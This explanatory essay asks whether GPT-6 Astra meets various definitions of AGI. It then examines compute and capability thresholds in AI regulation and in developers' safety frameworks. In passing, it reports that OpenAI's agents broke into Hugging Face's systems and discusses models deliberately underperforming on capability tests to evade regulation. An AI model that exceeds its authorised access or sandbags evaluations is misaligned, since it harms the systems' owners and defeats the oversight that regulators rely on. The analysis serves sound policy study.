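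Three days later Jensen Huang, the chief executive of NVIDIA, wrote on X that AGI had arrived, and credited Astra. Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, notes that Huang had already declared AGI in March, when he defined it as the ability to create a $1 billion company. His September post did not mention that standard. According to R&D World, in March he had in mind only a short-lived success, in which an AI agent's app goes viral and then fades, and he put the odds of 100,000 such agents building NVIDIA at "0%".

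Neither man named a test that Astra had passed. Both also had a financial interest, since OpenAI sells Astra and NVIDIA sells the chips that OpenAI trained it on. They could still be right, but their word adds little to the published results. OpenAI's written launch announcement gives many of those results and does not claim that Astra is AGI.

### What Astra did and what other models did

A claim about one model needs evidence from that model. The ARC-AGI-3 scores come from tests of Astra itself. OpenAI also reports that Astra helped prove that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers are at most 186 apart, improving on the previous best bound of 240.

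OpenAI's most famous results, on the Navier–Stokes problem and the unit distance conjecture, came from internal models, though Astra helped to formalize the Navier–Stokes result. GPT-4.5 was the model that passed a well-known Turing test in 2025, by convincing judges in text conversations that it was human. Failures also need to be matched to the right model. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, but TechRepublic reports that Astra was not involved.

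Scores also depend on the harness. TechRepublic reports that NVIDIA scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3 by giving Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 elaborate memory and tools, while the model scores only about 30% without them. Anyone who treats a near-perfect score as proof of AGI, whatever the harness, would also have to count Opus 5 as AGI.

### The ten tasks of Marcus and Brundage

AGI Society responded to the September claims by comparing Astra with the tests that researchers have proposed over the decades. It found that none is generally accepted. For the two tests in the oldest style, Turing's and one that requires a machine to create something its designers cannot explain, it could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models.

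Its list also includes ten tasks from a bet between Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of current AI, and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who left OpenAI in 2024. The tasks are:

1. Follow a new film, laugh at the right moments and summarize it without making anything up.
2. Read a new novel and reliably answer questions about its plot and characters.
3. Write short biographies and obituaries without obvious fabrications.
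4. Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours.
5. Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases.
6. Write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language description.
7. Write books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize.
8. Write screenplays good enough for an Oscar.
9. Make scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize.
10. Translate any published mathematical proof into a form that a computer can check.

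*Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* describes a bet between Marcus and Brundage. Brundage wins if AI can do eight of the ten tasks by the end of 2027. Marcus would then give $2,000 to charity. Otherwise Brundage would give $20,000, so the bet favors Brundage only if his chance of winning is better than 91%. At one point, 54 forecasters on Metaculus put Marcus's chance of winning at 83%.

A reader commenting on Marcus and Brundage's post objected that very few people could do tasks 7, 8 or 9. Forrester, a consultancy, thinks several of the tasks describe superintelligence more than AGI. The pass mark makes this objection decisive, because a system that did all seven of the other tasks would still fail. To pass, it would also have to do something that would make a person famous. The ten tasks are a reasonable subject for a bet, but as a test of AGI they measure genius as well as general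 intelligence.

The forum thread *On Progress Toward AGI* quotes Marcus as writing, when Astra came out, that no AI had succeeded at any of the ten tasks as far as he knew. Astra's game results are relevant to task 4 and its work on the Navier–Stokes proof to task 10, but they don't show that it can handle almost any game or any published proof. The terms refer to "AI systems" and don't make clear whether one system must do all eight tasks. If several systems can share the tasks, a win for Brundage would not show that any one system is general.

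### Astra against each definition

The table applies the main definitions of AGI to GPT-6 Astra. The two most lenient definitions come from people who think AGI existed before Astra. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that it had already arrived, and *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026) made the same argument in *Nature* seven months before Astra's release.

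| Definition | Evidence for | Evidence against | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agüera y Arcas and Norvig: a language model that can attempt almost any kind of mental task | It works on text, code, images and software of many kinds | None that matters under this definition | Met |
| Chen and colleagues: ordinary conversation plus expert performance in several fields | 96.0% on graduate-level science questions; 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath | The Turing test result came from GPT-4.5 | Met |
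| Goertzel: copes with situations quite different from those its creators expected | 99.9% on private games that differ from the public ones | Developers could have trained on similar games | Met for games; not tested elsewhere |
| ARC Prize: learns any skill a person can, as efficiently | Fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels | The games have fixed rules and clear goals | Not tested beyond games |
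| OpenAI's charter: outperforms humans at most economically valuable work | 72.6% on a test of operating a computer | 41.4% on AutomationBench; no published comparison with workers across occupations | Not tested |
| Morris and colleagues: matches the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks | Strong results in mathematics and programming | Nobody has compared it with skilled adults on a broad enough set of tasks | Not tested |
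| *A Definition of AGI*: full marks on ten abilities | Nearly perfect scores on abstract puzzles | No published score; GPT-5 had zero for storing new memories | Not tested |
| Burnell and colleagues: above the human median on ten faculties | Strong reasoning, and fast learning in games | Nobody has published such a profile for a real system | Not tested |
| Huang in March: creates a $1 billion company | None | Nobody has reported such a company | Not tested |
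| Marcus and Brundage: eight of ten tasks | Partial evidence on two tasks | Marcus knew of no success on any of them | Not met so far |
| Suleyman and Bhaskar: beats the smartest humans at every cognitive skill | Superhuman efficiency in many games | The newer GPT-6.2 Astra fell short of what Epoch AI expects of an employee | Not met |

The table has no row for Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence because that measure is a scale with no pass mark. Nobody has given Astra the Einstein test, which is closer to a test of genius than of general intelligence.

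The most common verdict is "not tested", and OpenAI could change some of those entries. TechRepublic found no score in the launch materials for GDPval, OpenAI's own benchmark of economically valuable work. That was a strange omission, because OpenAI's charter defines AGI by such work. TNW also reports that OpenAI revised five of its published figures after the launch, so a table like this should use the corrected ones.

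The economist Basil Halperin suggested to Roytburg that we look instead at real interest rates, meaning interest rates after inflation. Halperin's rule of thumb is that each extra percentage point of expected economic growth should raise them by about one point, so investors who expected AI to add ten points of growth would push rates up by about ten points. Astra's release barely moved them. This is decent evidence that investors didn't expect explosive economic growth, but it doesn't test Astra's abilities. A system could match people at most mental work and still take years to change the economy, because companies have to reorganize around it.

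### The case that AGI came before Astra

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig compared the language models of 2023 with ENIAC, a 1945 computer that was slow and awkward but could in principle run any program. They argued that the models were already general in the same way, since users could give them new tasks in plain language, and that better versions would only improve on that generality. Their argument about breadth works well against anyone who says a general system must also be excellent, but it sets the required level of performance so low that calling a system generally intelligent no longer helps an employer or a government decide anything.

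Chen and colleagues set a higher level. They start from a common informal definition, a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do, and argue that we should judge machines as we judge people. We infer another person's understanding from what they say and do, without looking inside their head, and no single test is conclusive.

Johnson, writing for the University of California, describes their three tiers of evidence. The first is basic literacy and adequate conversation. The second is expert performance, such as a gold medal at a mathematics olympiad, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent practical and creative reasoning. The third is revolutionary scientific discovery. They think models have already met the first two, and that the third can't be a requirement because hardly any human meets it.

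As evidence for the first tier, Chen and colleagues cite a Turing test in which judges took GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time, more often than they did the actual humans. For the second tier, they cite olympiad gold medals, help with proving theorems, and scientific hypotheses that experiments later confirmed. Different models did these things, so the argument is stronger for language models as a group than for any one of them.

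In the comments on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, the philosopher Tim Maudlin argues that we can't infer intelligence from behavior alone. He points out that a big enough look-up table, with a stored reply for every possible input, could hold any typed conversation without being intelligent. When a person answers well, our evidence of their intelligence also includes knowing that they have a human brain and aren't reading from a phone.

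The lookup-table example shows that good answers are not the same as intelligence, but it is less useful for judging a real machine. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{470}$ possible inputs of 100 tokens. The observable universe has only about $10^{80}$ atoms, so no real system could store an answer to every input. One that answers well across that range has to generalize somehow. Maudlin considers the table's size irrelevant, and he is right as far as defining intelligence goes. But a tester can check whether Astra has memorized its answers by giving it new, private tasks, where its success is hard to explain by storage.

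### Memory, mistakes, bodies and data

The interviewer in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* suggested that AGI might require continual learning, meaning that a model keeps learning after its training ends. Brockman replied that where the system stores memories, in the model or in a file of notes, is a detail as long as it can learn from its user and adapt. OpenAI has built such notes into Codex, its programming tool, where Astra can also search earlier parts of a long job.

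Even if a file of notes counts as memory, remembering instructions is only part of learning a job. A new bookkeeper becomes faster and makes fewer mistakes over the first year, and remembering more instructions explains only part of that improvement. Written instructions can also do harm. Brockman said that some of those OpenAI wrote for earlier models now make Astra perform worse. To test how well Astra learns a job, a tester could give it and some new employees the same series of jobs over several months, with the same corrections, and compare how much each improves.

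**Reliability.** *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, by Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, replies to the *Nature* article that high benchmark scores are not the same as flexibility in the real world. In a small example Halperin gave Roytburg, GPT-5.6 moved his old playlists to a new music service, but he had to supervise it for three hours.

Chen and colleagues answer that people also have false memories and confidently assert things that aren't true, which is a good reply to anyone who demands perfection. A commenter on Daily Nous makes a better objection, that a professor can usually tell you which of their answers are shaky, whereas a language model's errors are unpredictable. This difference matters a great deal in long jobs. A worker who makes a mistake on 1% of steps and never notices will finish a 100-step job without an error about 37% of the time ($0.99^{100}$).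 If the same worker catches and fixes nine mistakes out of ten, they will finish with no uncorrected errors about 90% of the time.

On OpenAI's internal test of false claims, Astra's error rate was 4.2%, compared with 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a big improvement, but the error rate doesn't measure how often Astra notices its own mistakes.

**Embodiment.** Some critics think that general intelligence needs a body. Chen and colleagues respond that we would call an alien intelligent even if it spoke to us only by radio, and that Stephen Hawking's physical limitations did not make him less intelligent. Daniel Story, another commenter on Daily Nous, argues that if AGI means doing almost all the cognitive tasks humans can do, and controlling a body is one of them, then the alien is intelligent but lacks part of what the definition requires.

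*Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) argues that whether to count physical tasks is a choice about what we value. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak proposed testing whether a machine can walk into an unfamiliar home and make coffee. Astra cannot do this without a robot. This limitation is irrelevant to a law firm but important to a government that wants to know whether AI could replace care workers.

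**Data efficiency.** Children learn to speak from far fewer words than a language model needs. Chen and colleagues reply that a chess master who took ten years to reach a given level is just as good as one who took a year. That is true of chess, but general intelligence also includes the ability to learn new things, and we should expect the quicker learner to get ahead if both players take up an unfamiliar game. The objection about data efficiency has weakened since the *Nature* article appeared in February 2026, because Astra has done so well on ARC-AGI-3, but it still applies to Astra's original training.

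### Why a vague word can still be useful

Brockman told Stratechery that AGI is "almost this blurry thing", and that the model to cross most people's threshold might be Astra, the one before it or the one after it. That kind of uncertainty is acceptable. Nobody can say which lost hair made a man bald, but some men are clearly bald and others clearly aren't. Chen and colleagues make the same point about intelligence, using humans as a clear example of something that has it and a pocket calculator as a clear example of something that doesn't.

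One standard account in philosophy holds that a vague statement is definitely true if it is true wherever we could reasonably draw the line, definitely false if it is false wherever we could reasonably draw it, and neither if the answer depends on which reasonable line we choose. On this account, "a calculator is AGI" is definitely false. If both the lenient and the strict definitions in the table are reasonable, "GPT-6 Astra is AGI" is neither definitely true nor definitely false, but we can still say exactly which definitions the model meets.

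Much of the disagreement about AGI is about what to measure rather than where to set the threshold. People who disagree about whether a man is bald still agree that the answer depends on his hair. But one person who says "AGI" may be thinking of paid work and another of learning speed, and a more precise threshold won't resolve that difference. So a speaker who says that AGI is blurry can fairly decline to name the exact day it arrived, but should still say what they are measuring. The AI researcher Toby Walsh told ACS, Australia's computing society, that the "general" in AGI probably means there will never be a single test.

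An arbitrary line can still be useful, as the drink-driving limit is, and it leaves officials less room for favoritism. With a fixed voting age, officials don't have to judge each voter's maturity, and it is harder for them to turn away people whose politics they dislike. A published line for AGI could do the same, as long as outsiders could check whether a system had crossed it.

### Moving the goalposts

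Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* describes the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter's argument that when a machine does something once thought uniquely human, people reclassify it as a mechanical skill and narrow their definition of "real intelligence". GPT-4.5's success in the Turing test, for instance, barely made the news. Chen and colleagues attribute "a dogmatic commitment to perpetual scepticism" to skeptics who always predict that AI will fail just beyond what it has already achieved.

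Sometimes the test really was bad. In 2003 Sanghi and Dowe described a program of about 960 lines that beat the human average on some IQ tests and could do nothing else. Nobody should have concluded that it was as intelligent as a person. Passing is strong evidence of general intelligence ($G$) only if systems without it rarely pass:

$$P(G\mid\text{pass})=\frac{P(\text{pass}\mid G)\,P(G)}{P(\text{pass}\mid G)\,P(G)+P(\text{pass}\mid\text{not }G)\,P(\text{not }G)}$$

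Suppose we think, before testing a system, that it has a 20% chance of being general, and that a general system would pass the test 90% of the time. If only 5% of other systems would pass, a pass raises the chance to 82%. If we then discover that half of them would pass, the same result raises the chance only to 31%. Lowering our estimate for this reason is ordinary learning from evidence.

A critic can show that they aren't moving the goalposts by naming something specific that the successful system still can't do, explaining why general intelligence requires it, and applying the same requirement to people. The objection "It forgets every correction by the next day" meets this standard, since a person with that problem would struggle in almost any job, but "It hasn't written a prizewinning screenplay" doesn't, because most people haven't either. The critic should also say in advance what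 result would change their mind, as Marcus did by making the bet, even if some of its tasks are too hard for their purpose.

People who announce AGI can change their standards too. Huang dropped his billion-dollar standard between March and September. Gizmodo notes that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had called AGI "not a super useful term" earlier in 2026, before Brockman welcomed everyone to the AGI era.

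### When Microsoft's money depended on AGI

For several years, the definition of AGI affected how much OpenAI would pay Microsoft and what technology it would share. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, and their agreement limited Microsoft's rights once OpenAI reached AGI. OpenAI's charter gave its public definition. In December 2024, The Information reported that the companies had also privately agreed on a financial test, under which OpenAI would reach AGI when its systems could generate about $100 billion in profits. The charter does not mention that figure.

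A profit test has the advantage that accountants can check it, but profit is weak evidence of intelligence. A popular narrow product could earn $100 billion, while a system that could do every human job would fail the test if competition forced its price down to its running cost.

OpenAI and Microsoft announced on October 28, 2025, that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Huxiu's *事实上，AGI不会按照我们想象的方式到来* (2026) reports that OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel confirmed AGI. Confirmation would also end Microsoft's access to OpenAI's confidential research methods, if that access had not already expired in 2030. Microsoft kept its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, including models made after AGI.

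These terms gave OpenAI a reason to declare AGI early and Microsoft a reason to dispute it, so an independent panel made sense. But creating the panel settled only who would decide, and left open what they should look for. If Blili-Hamelin and colleagues are right that every definition of AGI reflects a view of what is valuable, the experts could have agreed on all the facts about a model and still disagreed about whether it was AGI. In February 2026 the companies confirmed in a joint statement that the definition and the process had not changed.

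OpenAI and Microsoft dropped the trigger two months later. According to Huxiu, under the agreement of April 27, 2026, OpenAI's revenue payments run until 2030 regardless of its technical progress, and Microsoft's license, no longer exclusive, runs until 2032. Neither company can dispute when those dates arrive, though they are just as arbitrary as a test score. When Brockman declared the AGI era that September, no panel had to decide whether he was right, and OpenAI's payments to Microsoft did not change.

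## Using training compute to decide which models to examine

OpenAI and Microsoft replaced a trigger that experts could dispute with fixed dates. Lawmakers have made a similar choice in deciding which AI models to examine. The European Union, California and New York all select models first by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, usually counted in floating-point operations (FLOP).

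The main reason to use training compute is that a developer knows roughly how much it will use when it plans the training, months before there is a model to test. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, add that compute correlates with ability and risk, and that outsiders can verify it. For example, the company that rents out the chips knows how many ran and for how long without seeing the developer's code. In a report for the EU with the same main title, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) point out that compute also rises with cost, so the rules fall mainly on wealthy companies. Heim worked on both papers, so they are not independent endorsements.

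### Counting the operations

A rule of thumb gives the training compute $C$ of a language model:

$$C \approx 6ND$$

$N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of tokens in the training text. For each token, the model multiplies each parameter by a number and adds up the results, which takes about two operations per parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. For models that use only part of their network for each token, $N$ includes only the active parameters.

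A model with 100 billion active parameters and 16.7 trillion training tokens comes to

$$6 \times 10^{11} \times 1.67\times 10^{13} \approx 10^{25}$$

which is the EU's line. The largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters and about 15 trillion tokens, comes to $3.6\times10^{25}$, close to the $3.8\times10^{25}$ that Epoch AI estimates. The historical model talkie used only about a five-hundredth of the EU's figure.

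A regulator can check the result using the number of chips, their speed and the training time. If 10,000 chips can each do $10^{15}$ operations a second and the developer gets 40% of that speed in practice, they do $10^{25}$ operations in about 29 days. A large gap between this estimate and the original result would be a reason to ask questions.

Outsiders often have neither set of figures. In those cases, Epoch AI estimates compute from benchmark scores. Its estimates for models with known compute were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. This is accurate enough to identify a model far above the threshold, but too imprecise to classify one close to it.

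### What the three laws require

*Article 51* of the EU's AI Act, in the European Commission's text of July 2026, places a general-purpose model in a stricter class, "systemic risk", if it has high-impact capabilities. *Recital 111*, part of the Act's preamble, defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A model is presumed to have them if it was trained with more than $10^{25}$ FLOP.

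The Commission can also put a model in this class when its compute is below the threshold. The law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces the criteria in *Annex 13 Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models*. They include benchmark results, autonomy, access to tools, the size of the model and its training data, and reach. The Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the market once it is available to 10,000 registered business users in the EU.

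*Article 52* gives a developer two weeks to notify the Commission after its model crosses the compute threshold, or after it learns that the model will. With the notification, the developer can argue that the model is an exception because it poses no systemic risk. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says the developer can do this by showing that the model doesn't match the most advanced ones. The extra duties apply from the moment the model crosses the threshold, even while the Commission considers the argument. If the Commission agrees, the duties end when it tells the developer.

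Under a lower threshold, the Commission generally treats a model as general-purpose if it took more than $10^{23}$ FLOP to train and can generate language, images or video. Its developer then has to document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content.

California's SB 53 sets its compute threshold ten times higher than the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that the compute total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run. New York's RAISE Act originally had a second test, a training cost above $100 million, but MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final version covers the same models as California's law.

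| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line | More than $10^{25}$ FLOP, or equivalent capabilities or impact | More than $10^{26}$ operations | More than $10^{26}$ operations |
| Main duties | Notify the Commission, test the model (including by attacking it), reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, protect the model from theft | Publish a safety framework and transparency reports, assess catastrophic risks, report critical incidents | Much the same as California, with incident reports due within 72 hours and a summary of risks from internal use every three months |
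| Penalties | Up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million | Civil penalties | Up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one |
| Timing | Duties began in August 2025 and enforcement in August 2026 | Signed in September 2025 | Takes effect on January 1, 2027 |

The EU has the strongest powers. The Commission can evaluate models before release and restrict access to them, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). The American laws mainly require developers to publish what they are doing. California requires a framework in which a company explains how it identifies and reduces catastrophic risks, secures unreleased models and governs its own use of them (Latham & Watkins, *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*).

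The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* adds a revenue threshold to the compute threshold. It puts most duties on "large" developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A smaller developer above the compute threshold still has to publish basic facts about its model and report critical incidents, but the clause on civil penalties refers only to large developers. A new company with almost no revenue could therefore spend a billion dollars of investors' money on training and not face those penalties.

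### How many models are above the lines

By about mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 publicly disclosed models trained with at least $10^{25}$ FLOP, and another 22 that it thought were below that threshold but couldn't rule out. Only two of its numerical estimates were above $10^{26}$: xAI's Grok-3, at $4.6\times10^{26}$, and Claude Opus 4, at a much more speculative $1.5\times10^{26}$.

The current numbers are certainly higher. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects about 30 notable models above $10^{26}$ FLOP by the start of 2027, with a plausible range of 10 to 80, and more than 200 by the start of 2030. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts between 103 and 306 models above the EU's lower threshold by the end of 2028.

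Erben and colleagues recommend using a training-compute threshold to select the 10 to 20 most advanced models, but the EU's threshold covered more than that in 2025. France and Germany wanted to raise it to spare local companies, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). The Commission can raise the threshold without a new law, and *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) lists a review among that year's priorities. But in April the Commission still hadn't committed to a change, according to *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026), and the July text left the threshold unchanged.

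Whether to raise the threshold depends on its purpose. If the aim is to examine whichever models are the most advanced, the threshold should rise with the compute of the largest training run, which grows 4.6-fold a year in Epoch AI's median projection. A threshold of $10^{25}$ in 2023 should then have risen to about $10^{27}$ by 2026. The Act's definition of high-impact capabilities suggests that the Act has this aim, because the definition compares each model with the best ones available.

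A model that can help someone make a pathogen is just as dangerous after a better model comes out. If the aim is to catch every model with a particular dangerous ability, the compute threshold should fall over time, because producing that ability takes less and less compute. A single threshold can't keep serving both this aim and the aim of singling out the most advanced models. A regulator could require a short set of tests for the most dangerous abilities above the old threshold and apply the full list of duties only above a higher one.

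### How compute misleads

**Better algorithms.** If improved training methods halve the compute needed for a given ability every year, an ability that took $10^{25}$ FLOP in 2023 would take an eighth of that in 2026, well below the EU's threshold. Epoch AI's tests of its method include a likely example. Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B used $7.9\times10^{24}$ FLOP, just under the threshold, but had the benchmark scores Epoch would expect from a model trained with $1.5\times10^{25}$. That difference is within the method's usual error, so it is only weak evidence about this model.

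**Learning from larger models.** A developer can train a small model on text generated by a large one. Suppose the large model has a trillion active parameters and generates a trillion tokens. This takes about two operations per parameter for each token, or $2\times10^{24}$ operations. Training a student model with 10 billion parameters on that text takes only $6\times10^{22}$. Recital 111 counts the compute used to generate synthetic data, but the total is only about a fifth of the EU threshold. New York's definition doesn't mention synthetic data. If it excludes that compute, the student uses less than a thousandth of the state's threshold. Neither text mentions the compute used to train the large model.

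A compute threshold can also miss changes made to somebody else's model. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that fine-tunes a model takes on a provider's duties only if it uses more than a third of the compute that trained the original. Fine-tuning that removes a model's safeguards could use a tiny fraction of that amount.

Computing done while a model is in use can raise its ability without changing its training compute. Preserving GPT-6 Astra's reasoning between requests greatly raised its score on ARC-AGI-3. Running agents in teams also adds ability. The 10,000 agents that solved the Navier–Stokes problem in 88 hours ran for a combined total of about 100 years, but their model's training compute would have been the same if OpenAI had run only one.

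Adding this computation to the total wouldn't help much, because a small increase in the total can make a large difference to what a system achieves. Suppose each of those agents ran a model with 100 billion active parameters and wrote 100 tokens a second. Together they would have used about $6\times10^{22}$ operations, less than 1% of what it takes to train such a model on 16.7 trillion tokens.

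Epoch AI looked for narrow models in biology, audio and game-playing trained with more than $10^{25}$ operations and found none. A dangerous model trained only on genetic sequences would probably fall outside all three laws however much compute it used, because they cover only models with a general range of uses.

### The case for a crude filter

Defenders of compute thresholds accept many of these problems. Erben and colleagues describe how the link between compute and ability has weakened, but still call compute the best measure available before release. Heim and Koessler propose using compute to choose which models to examine further, and using that examination to judge whether they are dangerous. On this view, compute can be useful even though it is a poor measure of intelligence, just as an airport metal detector can be useful without measuring how dangerous a passenger is.

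This is a good reply to complaints that the line catches harmless models. A false alarm means some testing and paperwork for the developer, and in the EU the developer can ask for an exemption. The reply is less convincing about dangerous models that the line misses, because nobody may examine them. The EU can designate models below the line, but that helps only if somebody notices that one is unusually capable, perhaps after its release. The developer of a model below the line must also notify the Commission if the model has high-impact capabilities, but this relies on the developer's own assessment. New York's definition of a frontier model excludes a model trained with $10^{25}$ operations, however capable it is.

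Filtering by training compute works best for the largest general-purpose models, whose developers are few and well known. A regulator needs another way to assess the capabilities of small models trained on the outputs of large ones.

### Lines drawn by capability

The AI Act already allows the EU to classify a model by measured capability, and Hobbhahn, Hovy and colleagues (2025), in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, propose a way to do it. A tester would give the model a varied set of benchmarks, such as graduate-level science questions, competition mathematics and programming tasks, and combine the results into a weighted score. In simplified form,

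$$S(m)=\sum_i w_i\,s_i(m)$$

where $s_i(m)$ is model $m$'s score on benchmark $i$. The weights $w_i$ come from a statistical analysis of how existing models' scores vary together, similar to the one Krakauer used to look for a counterpart of Spearman's *g* in language models. The authority picks a reference model, and any model that reaches its score has high-impact capabilities.

This test would catch an efficient small model that a compute threshold misses, but it has weaknesses that compute doesn't. Nobody can run it until the model exists. The best models would soon reach the ceiling of any fixed set of benchmarks, which is one reason the proposal calls for an update every six months. Although a company that wants to announce AGI benefits from a high score, one that wants to avoid regulation has a reason to score just below the reference model, and the proposal includes measures against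 deliberate underperformance. A high total is also weak evidence of any particular danger, because a model can be excellent at mathematics and unable to help someone make a weapon.

A law or treaty that used superintelligence as its threshold would be even harder to apply. If superintelligence means outperforming the best humans across nearly all mental tasks, the drafters would have to list the tasks, name the experts for each one, and decide what share counts as "nearly all". Inspectors would then need tests hard enough to show that a system is better than the best humans, and a way to tell whether it was deliberately underperforming. Those tests would come too late for a treaty meant to prevent superintelligence, because the system would already exist. Such a treaty would need a different threshold that inspectors could check before training began, and a limit on training compute is the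 obvious candidate.

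## Setting thresholds for dangerous abilities

Regulators can use training compute to choose which models to examine, but examiners still have to decide what would make a model dangerous. Developers use capability thresholds, which are stated levels of dangerous ability that call for stronger safeguards. A risk threshold is instead a level of expected harm considered unacceptable, such as a certain number of deaths a year. Ability is easier to test than risk, so developers mostly base their rules on ability and try to set each capability threshold where the risk would become unacceptable.

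The best-known sets of rules are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. Each company chose its own thresholds. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) point out in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* that California penalizes a developer for breaking its own framework, but not for missing a standard that all developers share.

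### From a harm to a safeguard

A developer or regulator can get from a feared harm to a working rule in seven steps:

1. Name the harm and say how large it has to be.
2. Describe how it would come about, including who would cause it.
3. Find the human skill that now stops most people who might try.
4. State the ability that would remove that limit if an AI model had it.
5. Choose tests that can stand in for that ability.
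6. Set an alert level below the threshold, to leave time to prepare.
7. Fix the safeguards that the developer must have in place once a model reaches the threshold.

Existing definitions of catastrophic harm vary widely in how much harm they require. Anterola and colleagues summarize California's and New York's laws as covering risks that could contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) uses "catastrophic" only for the most severe harms, such as threats to human existence, and leaves the legal definitions to separate documents. An attack that killed 200 people would be catastrophic under the state laws but not in Anthropic's sense.

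OpenAI narrowed its list of harms in 2025. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, a danger has to be plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible to be on the list. Requiring a danger to be measurable makes the framework easier to apply, but it could exclude a serious one that nobody knows how to measure yet. OpenAI keeps a second list, of research categories, for risks it understands less well.

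The second and third steps matter because an attack usually has several stages and fails if any one of them fails. If $p_i$ is the chance of getting through stage $i$ after completing the earlier ones, the chance of overall success is

$$P=p_1\times p_2\times\dots\times p_k$$

A model that helps with the hardest stage of an attack can add more risk than one that perfects all the easier stages. Suppose an attack has four stages, all of them necessary, with chances of success of 50%, 50%, 50% and 2%. The overall chance is 0.25%. A model that makes the first three stages certain to succeed raises the overall chance to 2%, while a model that only increases the last stage's chance to 50% raises it to 6.25%.

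In biology, Anterola and colleagues sort the stages by whether people are held back by a lack of information, hands-on laboratory skill, or access to materials. Language models have helped most with information, though laboratory automation and specialized design software are starting to lower the other barriers. Some stages can be completed by any one of several routes. If two independent routes each work 10% of the time, the stage succeeds 19% of the time, so a calculation that includes only one route underestimates the danger.

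None of the seven steps requires deciding whether the model is generally intelligent. The model only has to supply what the attackers lack, which it could do even if it lacked most of the ten abilities in *A Definition of AGI*. On the other hand, a system that matched the median adult at every mental task would be AGI by some definitions, but the median adult can't teach a science graduate anything useful about making a weapon.

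### The wording for biology and cyberattacks

The table paraphrases the thresholds in Anthropic's July 2026 policy, OpenAI's April 2025 framework and Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework. All three companies also have thresholds for AI that automates AI research.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, lower | Significantly helps people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and use a weapon that could do catastrophic damage | "High": gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats | Helps people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale |
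| Biology, upper | Can replace the scarce experts whom a well-resourced team would need to develop a new weapon | "Critical": enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole technical process without people | None |
| Cyber, lower | None | "High": automates entire attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automates finding and exploiting useful flaws | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale |
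| Cyber, upper | None | "Critical": finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without people, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal | None |

OpenAI's wording may soon change. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting its framework because models were approaching or reaching its highest levels.

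The companies largely agree on the lower biology threshold. They differ more on cyberattacks, where OpenAI describes what a model can do and Google DeepMind describes the harm that would result. OpenAI would rate a model High if it could run whole attacks by itself, even if defenders could block nearly all of them, but that model might not reach Google DeepMind's threshold.

Measuring "help" also requires a baseline. OpenAI's lower biology threshold uses the tools available in 2021, Anthropic's upper one uses a world with only the best AI models of 2023, and Google DeepMind uses a world without generative AI. A fixed baseline ensures that small gains from successive models count toward the threshold. Suppose each new model raises an attacker's chance of success by one percentage point over the last, and the threshold is an increase of five points. If testers compare each model only with the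 one before it, none crosses the threshold, even after ten models have added ten points in total.

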